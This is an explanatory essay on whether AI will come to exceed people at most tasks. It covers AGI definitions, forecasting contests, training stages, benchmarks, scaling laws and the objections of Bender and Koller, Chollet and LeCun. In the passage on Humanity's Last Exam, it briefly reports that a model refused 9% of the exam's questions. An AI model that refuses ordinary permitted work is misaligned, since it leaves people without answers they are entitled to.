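# Whether AI Progress Will Surpass Human Ability Across Most Tasks

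## What the claim is and the terms it uses

The claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to do most tasks better than people. This is more ambitious than saying that machines can outdo people at single tasks, which they have done for decades. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, and in 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. On this view, the kind of system that drafts a letter would also diagnose an illness, write a program and plan an experiment, all better than the people who do that work now.

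The claim depends on a distinction between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does one kind of task. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays better than anyone alive but does nothing else. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that a narrow system generally needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it if the task or its setting changes even slightly. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for. A system's breadth is separate from its strength. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman (better than the best person) but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could hardly write a good paragraph.

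*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems on both dimensions. It labels each system narrow or general, then rates its performance against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" the 90th, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than all of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, got only the lowest general rating, "emerging", because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this coarse split between narrow and general, and prefer five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

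A general system that performs at or above human level on most or all mental tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions differ considerably, in ways that matter to the claim.

### Versions of the claim

"Most tasks" is easy to confuse with "all tasks". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, set the threshold at more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of what current occupations involve, with machines doing each task better than the median person paid to do it. The two definitions also weight tasks differently. Counting tasks on a list gives a rare task the same weight as a common one, while OpenAI's wording gives the most weight to the work that the most money is spent on.

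*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked about every task, rather than most tasks. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years, but they suspected the framing of the questions and thought respondents might picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The forecasts are weak evidence about dates because they shift by decades with the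 wording of the question.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must include physical work. Morris and colleagues think a robot body would make a system more general but is not required for AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus implicitly disagrees, since one of his five proposed tests is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition could include plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

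The claim also depends on which people a system is compared with. The percentiles in the DeepMind levels refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a wider group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. It would place each system within that sample on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. A system could easily be at the 99th percentile of such a sample in radiology and still be worse than the median radiologist. Neither scale compares systems with organisations, though a hospital or a research laboratory can do things that its best member cannot.

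Whether a machine counts as surpassing people can also depend on cost. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, well above the average online worker, but it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. That result would not meet the definition in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which requires machines to do the work "more cheaply". OpenAI's definition does not mention cost. Both Grace and colleagues and Morris and colleagues agree that the claim is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

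In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The test applied several families of definition to the same systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a human-style profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether the systems replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts are open to dispute.

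### One task under several versions

Forecasting is a good example of this. Forecasters give probabilities for questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In late 2026, "AI forecasts better than people" is true under some versions of the claim, false under others, and undecided under at least one.

The undecided version compares a team of AI programs with a team of people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, puts the same questions to AI programs ("bots") and to ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of leading bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish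 from chance.

Whether the best individual forecasters beat AI systems depends on the contest. In that same summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was in first place on 20 August. AI systems held the top two places when the contest closed in September. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

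A lower bar gives a clearer answer, though the result still depends on which people the AI is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and against them the bot also ranked 33rd, in the lower half. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it found several systems statistically level with the median superforecaster, but its human forecasts date from 2024 and it had to extrapolate from them.

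AI forecasts cost far less than human ones. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander bought an AI forecast of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters would need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

Conditional questions change the forecasting task slightly by asking how one event would change the odds of another, for instance how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In November, specialists told Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

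### How developers make a language model

These results come from systems built on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it to predict text, and can then train it further to answer questions, write and act.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program then computes the prediction error, or loss:

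$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to each $x_t$. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The network learns things like grammar and geography to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone entering them by hand.

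After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may write more exam questions, because exam papers usually list one question after another. Developers therefore fine-tune it. They train it on examples of good answers, many of them written by people, and then ask human raters to compare pairs of the model's own answers. They use those ratings to train a second network to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well with that network. Raters sometimes prefer wrong answers, so this procedure can reward wrong answers too.

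The newest stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model tries a problem many times, usually writing out long working. A program checks each result by comparing a number with an answer key, running computer code against a set of tests, or putting a formal proof through a proof checker. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. No person has to write or rate a solution, so the model can practise on far more problems than people could mark, and it can find methods that were not in its training text. The method depends on the automatic check, and no program can judge a joke nearly as reliably as it can mark a sum.

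Developers also connect the finished model to tools such as a browser or a code editor and let it take many steps by itself. A model set up this way is called an agent. The forecasting bots are agents, with extra software that guides the model through its research. The added tools and software make it harder to tell what a test has measured. Burnell and colleagues want testers to assess the whole system, tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The drawback, they admit, is that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it.

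### Benchmarks and their faults

Most comparisons between systems use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when all the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Systems can match the human score without saturating a benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the superforecaster median on ForecastBench is a reference point and not a ceiling, so the benchmark can still rank systems that score above that median.

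Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is harder to see. Language models train on much of the public internet, which includes a great many test questions. If a model has trained on those questions or close copies of them, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Burnell and colleagues say that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public and therefore exposed. They recommend private questions, independent third-party audits, and several formats for each ability, so that a quirk of one format cannot inflate the result. They also want the human volunteers to work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. Questions about future events largely avoid contamination, because there is no answer to memorise when the system makes its forecast.

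### AI-complete problems and Moravec's paradox

Two older ideas about which tasks are hard for machines led people to give special weight to explaining a joke, imitating an author and answering a common-sense question, even though these tasks are not especially valuable.

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Similarly, an AI-complete problem is one that only a machine with general intelligence could solve, so solving one would mean solving the rest. Researchers considered computer vision, understanding language and handling unexpected circumstances AI-complete because they thought such tasks could require almost any piece of knowledge. Understanding a joke, for example, may depend on a spelling, an office custom or what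 the listener wrongly assumes, and nobody can write down in advance everything a machine would need to know. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs made of rules for a particular subject, seemed to support this view because they worked within their subject but failed when something unforeseen came up.

The analogy is loose because computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas AI-completeness is still an informal judgement. Machine translation was once considered AI-complete, but language models now do it routinely. This could mean that translation never needed general intelligence or that these models have some. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the second view, and suggests in Musser's article that language itself is "AGI-complete" because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

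The other idea is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Others extended the idea from bodies and senses to everyday understanding, which people also manage without apparent effort. People who held either idea considered chess and arithmetic poor guides to what machines would do next, and jokes a much better one. This is why it drew so much attention when language models began to explain jokes in 2022.

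### The strongest systems in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the strongest AI systems are language models that work as agents, alone or in teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI suggested in September that its model Astra might amount to AGI, but other researchers dispute this. The best systems forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions but worse on conditional ones.

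AI has exceeded expectations most in mathematics. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving long-standing open problems within 27 years, such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

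## The case that AI will exceed people at most tasks

Well before AI settled any famous conjecture, people were arguing that progress would go this far. In 2022, an introductory essay on the risks of advanced AI made the case from what computers could and could not do at the time. The essay contrasted classical programming with machine learning. In classical programming, which produced Deep Blue, a programmer breaks a goal such as winning at chess into steps simple enough for a machine to carry out blindly. Machine learning, which developers use to make language models, replaces those steps with training.

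The writers admitted that this amounts to curve-fitting. But by 2022 curve-fitting had produced essays as good as an average student's, pictures in the style of Salvador Dalí, and explanations of jokes from Google's language model PaLM. Machines were already better than anyone at Go and many Atari games. The writers concluded that if the trend continued, machine learning would exceed people at a fast-growing list of tasks, though they allowed that progress might instead stall for years. In 2025 AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, made much the same case with newer systems and figures for how fast the inputs to AI were growing.

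Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. One general training method has produced the ability to explain jokes, imitate styles and use common sense, without anyone programming these abilities.
2. Abilities rise as developers put in more resources, such as computing power and data.
3. Human ability is not an upper limit.
4. The tasks that AI cannot yet do are not different in kind from those it has mastered.

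Therefore AI may come to exceed people at most tasks.

The argument extends a pattern from tasks that AI has mastered to tasks that it has not, so it is not a proof. Its conclusion is limited to most tasks, and could still be true if AI never surpassed people at a few.

### One training method, many abilities

For most of AI's history, each new ability required a new program. A team that wanted a machine to translate wrote grammar rules or collected translated sentences, and that work didn't help another team recognise cats in photographs. Language models changed this. According to AISafety.info, by early 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o alone could hold a conversation, tutor, give sensible advice on many subjects, and translate between language pairs it had not specifically trained on. With suitable prompting or some extra training, such a model could also play chess at about an intermediate level,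 just from transcripts of games.

Explaining jokes is stronger evidence than tutoring because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. The 2022 essay treated the paradox as recently overcome. It suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the best systems could by then do anything a person can do in a few seconds of thought, such as naming the objects in a picture or getting the gist of a joke.

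There is some quantitative evidence that learning from one kind of text helps with others. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured how well the models predicted books and Wikipedia articles. The models did worse on the books and articles by a roughly constant amount, but improved on them about as fast as on the training text. The experiment tested only human writing, so it is weak evidence on whether the gains would extend to physical tasks such as repairing an engine.

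A weakness of the 2022 essay was that most of the superhuman systems it listed, such as the Go programs, were narrow. The general systems were superhuman at very little beyond predicting the next word and recalling facts. Gato, a DeepMind model, could play games, label images and control a robot arm, but it was not superhuman at these tasks. The argument therefore depended on one system becoming both general and superhuman, which had barely begun to happen. The case is stronger now that general systems do skilled software work.

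### The bitter lesson

The belief that more resources make AI more capable rests partly on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. Some of these researchers complained that this was brute force and not how people play. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in the 1970s. In computer vision, researchers once wrote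 programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks with very few built-in assumptions later did much better.

Sutton's explanation is that research projects are short. Over a few years, the computing power available to a team hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a system is to add what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper. Search and learning can use the extra power, but hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make that power harder to use. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, designers could build a machine that explains jokes without having a theory of humour.

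The history is suggestive, but Sutton chose the cases, and his essay covers successes, not the projects that used a great deal of computing power and failed. All four fields also had a clear measure of success, such as winning the game or transcribing the right word. Language models are a debatable example of the lesson, because Sutton wanted systems "that can discover like we can", and a language model starts by learning what people have already discovered and written down.

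### Scaling laws

A scaling law puts numbers on the relation between resources and results. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss of each. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computing power and had plenty of data, the results fitted a simple formula:

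$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power spent on training, and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A hundred times the computing power cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing power.

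Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. With ten times the computing power, its loss would fall by 11% to about 2.67, and the probability would rise to about 7%.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The design of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. The relation with computing power held over a roughly hundred-million-fold range, with no sign of bending at the upper end. Developers were willing to spend so much on larger models mainly because this regularity let them predict the loss before paying for the training.

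The formula also means that returns diminish, because each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much computation as the last. Supporters of the argument reply that the inputs have been growing exponentially too. According to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, cited by AISafety.info, as of April 2025 spending on the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, computation per dollar by 1.35, and software efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply to slightly more than a tenfold increase each year. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that would lower the loss by about 11% a year, for as long as developers could keep multiplying their budgets.

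The formula cannot hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable, because a writer could often have chosen any of several next words, so no model can bring the loss down to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version with a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power a developer used, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as computing power increases. Different experimental conditions can give different slopes, so the paper treats a scaling law as a description of results under particular conditions, not as a universal theorem.

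Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their formulas would contradict each other. Their recipe for efficient training used most extra computing power on larger models and let the amount of data grow slowly. Eventually, the computing formula would predict a lower loss than that much data could support. They expected this to happen at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, but thought each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recipe in 2022 to give data a much larger share.

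The trend would be easier to trust beyond the tested range if someone could explain it. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still called the reason unclear. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues partly explained it in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They predicted the exponent for data from two properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model gets more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched results from models trained on two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. But the theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, so it does not explain why the loss falls as it does with computing power.

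### Why a lower loss does not tell which abilities appear

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a language model's loss, not the capabilities people want from it. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, comparing the loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. They wrote that smooth improvement in the loss likewise "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

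Loss is a poor guide to specific abilities partly because it is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving each correct answer a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty, its average loss falls by only about 0.0007. Predicting place names slightly better could reduce the loss by the same amount. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

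In a task with many steps, a single mistake can ruin the whole result. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will do so about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Supporters therefore cannot use a scaling law to predict when, or whether, a model will be able to run a business. A small fall in the loss is also not evidence that ability has improved only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between the loss and its floor may be what matters, in which case a slight improvement close to the floor could be a large improvement in practice.

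### The rise on Humanity's Last Exam

Since the loss does not settle the matter, supporters also point to rising test scores. By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which shows the rise most clearly, was an attempt to make a test hard enough to last. It has 2,500 questions, much harder than MMLU's, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees. One is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

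Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed could go forward. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, after more than 70,000 attempts, and experts then reviewed them. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%. The models were also badly overconfident, frequently giving wrong answers with high stated confidence. Phan and colleagues nevertheless thought a model could plausibly score above 50% by the end of 2025. In April 2025, AISafety.info still described progress on the exam as only modest.

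Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

The comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat. Phan and colleagues removed questions that models of the time could answer, so those models were bound to score badly. Tools such as web search and running code also raise scores. The *Humanity's Last Exam* entry for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, lists 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. That eight-point difference is far too small to explain a 66-point rise, though it may vary between models. Outside testing also found a large rise. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, even though the model refused 9% of the questions.

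Web search can contaminate the results, because people discuss the exam's questions online. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages with these discussions, had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such pages, and marked those answers wrong.

The scores are good evidence that abilities are rising, but weaker evidence about which resource is responsible, because developers both changed their training methods and used more computing power between o1 and Fable 5.2. The exam is also limited to questions with short answers that someone already knows. Phan and colleagues said from the start that a high score would show expert-level performance on such questions, but would not by itself show that a system could do research independently or was AGI.

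### Beyond human level

The 2022 essay gave physical reasons to think that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, sends signals at around 50 metres a second, and has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. Developers can make a computer system larger and faster, and can run thousands of copies once it is trained. Narrow systems had already surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, which showed that human ability is not a limit on every task.

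The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could far surpass any person, "however clever", in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first such machine by 2000.

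The philosopher David Chalmers made this argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He separated three levels of AI: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce human-level AI, and to do it faster.

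Going from human-level AI to AI above that level depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not an extendible method, since getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software is not clearly one either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. If such a method produced a human-level system, it would be odd for it to stop working at exactly that point.

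Chalmers considered the objection that AI might not surpass human intelligence, either because people are already about as intelligent as anything can be or because they can create intelligence only up to their own level. He thought neither idea very plausible in advance, but did not rule them out. The objection carries more weight when the method for building AI depends on human examples, as pretraining does.

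Chalmers took more seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion would stall. If a 10% gain in intelligence in one generation of machines led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. That would be enough to exceed people, but it would be far from an explosion. Machines could also become more intelligent without becoming much better at designing other machines.

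In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. A system slightly better than the best person at three-quarters of tasks would fall well short of this definition, but it would still satisfy the claim that AI will exceed people at most tasks.

Good's argument, however, suggests that people would not have to solve each remaining task first, because machines that became better than people at designing AI could work on those tasks themselves. Chalmers showed that this requires the ability to design machines to bring other abilities with it. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. For example, a machine that is better at programming might also be better at science without being any wiser.

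### The tasks that remain

The last premise is that nothing fundamental separates the tasks AI can do from those it cannot. In a 2025 article on whether human-level AI would come soon, AISafety.info pointed out that there was no widespread agreement on any clear, qualitative ingredient that AI lacked. It suggested that training similar systems with more computing power might be enough, an idea known as the scaling hypothesis, and that if it were not, a few new ideas might be.

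The strongest version of the premise cites a record of failed predictions about what machines could not do, from recognising cats to translation and jokes. The 2022 essay added that, for all but a few tasks, someone had shown that a machine could at least make a start. It also compared AI with human evolution. Early humans were never trained to build space shuttles, but the abilities they evolved for other purposes turned out to be enough.

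The record is less decisive than it looks. Machine learning has probably mastered the tasks best suited to it, those with plenty of examples to learn from or a quick way to check the answer, so they are not a fair sample of the tasks that remain. Sceptics disagree about what AI is missing, but one of them could still be right. Starting a task can also be much easier than finishing it. Chalmers noted that every approach to AI had led to optimism and then disappointment, often when the optimism had seemed reasonable.

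### Which premise each opposing view rejects

People who think language models only imitate human writing reject the premise that human ability does not limit AI. They argue that a system that learns to reproduce what people wrote has no way to become better than those people. Many of them also question whether explaining a joke or copying a style shows the understanding that supporters of the argument see in it.

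Others accept that one training method can produce many abilities, but think AI is gaining a collection of specialised skills rather than a general ability. In their view, more resources improve the skills that developers have data or automatic checks for, but do much less for other skills, so the premise that abilities rise with resources is true only of some tasks.

Other critics emphasise real-world limits. They can accept the evidence about jokes, scaling laws and exam scores and still reject the premise that the remaining tasks are like those AI has already mastered. Running a project for a year or nursing a patient involves surprises, physical contact and slow feedback, which are largely absent from the tasks AI has mastered so far.

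## Three opposing views: imitation, specialised skill and real-world limits

### Fluent output without understanding

People who consider language models imitators think a machine can write excellent sentences without knowing what any of them mean. Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave this objection its best-known form. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They separate the form of language from its meaning. Form is whatever an observer can record, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker is trying to communicate:

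$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of possible expressions, $I$ is the set of things people intend to communicate, and $M$ is the set of pairs that match an expression with its intention. Understanding an expression means finding the intention paired with it. A text-only model's training data contains many members of $E$ but none of $I$, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

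They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

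The octopus can handle small talk because it has seen plenty of it. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can reply with a compliment, as B did for A's other ideas, and A will probably take this for a real opinion. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

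The octopus in the story can be as intelligent and patient as anyone likes. If it still fails, the cause is its lack of contact with the world, which neither a larger model nor more text would fix. Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. They imagine training a model on all published Java programs without ever showing it what any program does with an input. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program and give the right output.

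If the argument is right, a system trained only on text will do well when a conversation resembles earlier ones and fail when the answer depends on something the text does not cover. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its continuations were useless. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the argument can reply that the internet, unlike the islanders' messages, contains a lot about bears. That may well be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since nobody has a good way to tell in advance which questions are new enough to test it.

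Critics can also argue that text does carry information about the world. The islanders' messages follow patterns because ropes stretch and coconuts fall, so the best way to predict the messages may be to build something that works like a model of ropes and coconuts. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) provides materials for teaching this dispute to undergraduates.

A narrower reply is that the argument no longer applies to the leading systems. Bender and Koller applied it only to models trained on form alone, and allowed that other kinds of data might supply some meaning. Developers now train models on images as well as text. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, they also run the programs a model writes and reward it according to the results, which are missing from the training data in the Java example.

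Even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding, AI could surpass people at most tasks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without understanding what a king was. The objection weakens the claim only if a lack of understanding eventually causes AI to fail at tasks that matter.

### Skill bought with data

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which was that researchers were measuring skill at particular tasks and calling it intelligence. He did not argue that machines lack understanding.

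Developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task to almost any level by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play with only a small selection of the game's characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

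Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. The full formula includes weights for the level of skill and the value of each task. Without them, it looks roughly like this:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

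Priors are how much of the solution the system had from the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system could not have learned from practice. If a test only repeats the practice material, that difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score is no evidence of intelligence. If one system learns a new card game in 20 hands and another reaches the same standard after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, provided it did not start with more knowledge of cards.

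The formula can guide test design but cannot produce actual scores, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would do a job, and no general method can find that length. Chollet instead built a practical test, the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles and rely only on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea of an object. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, uses small games with unexplained rules.

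Chollet's account predicts that scores will rise fastest where developers have plenty of data or an automatic check, and that the same systems will do much worse on tasks that are new to them. AI could still surpass people at most tasks. If developers can use data or automatic checks to make a system skilled at one task, they can do the same for thousands, and an employer may not care how a system became good at tax returns. Chollet's definition matters more for work that keeps changing, because the task may be different by the time a developer has collected enough data. How far his argument limits the claim therefore depends on how much human work is new in this sense, which nobody has measured well.

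In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks larger would not be enough to make them reason reliably, and that researchers needed to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against assuming that success at narrow tasks is a step towards general intelligence. She repeated a joke from the Dreyfus brothers, two early critics of AI, that this assumption is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

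### The 2026 case against predicting the next token

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks developers are training their models to predict the wrong thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), a position paper LeCun co-wrote with three others, is mainly about specialisation, but it also contains a recent version of his case against language models.

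Part of the case is that errors accumulate over a long answer, just as they do over a task with many steps. If every token has a probability $e$ of being a mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no mistakes is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, its chance of writing a 1,000-token answer without an error is about one in 23,000. Goldfeder and colleagues say this makes models brittle on long tasks. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models now routinely check their work, run the code they write and fix it. They also complete programs far longer than 1,000 tokens, so their errors can't be accumulating in this simple way.

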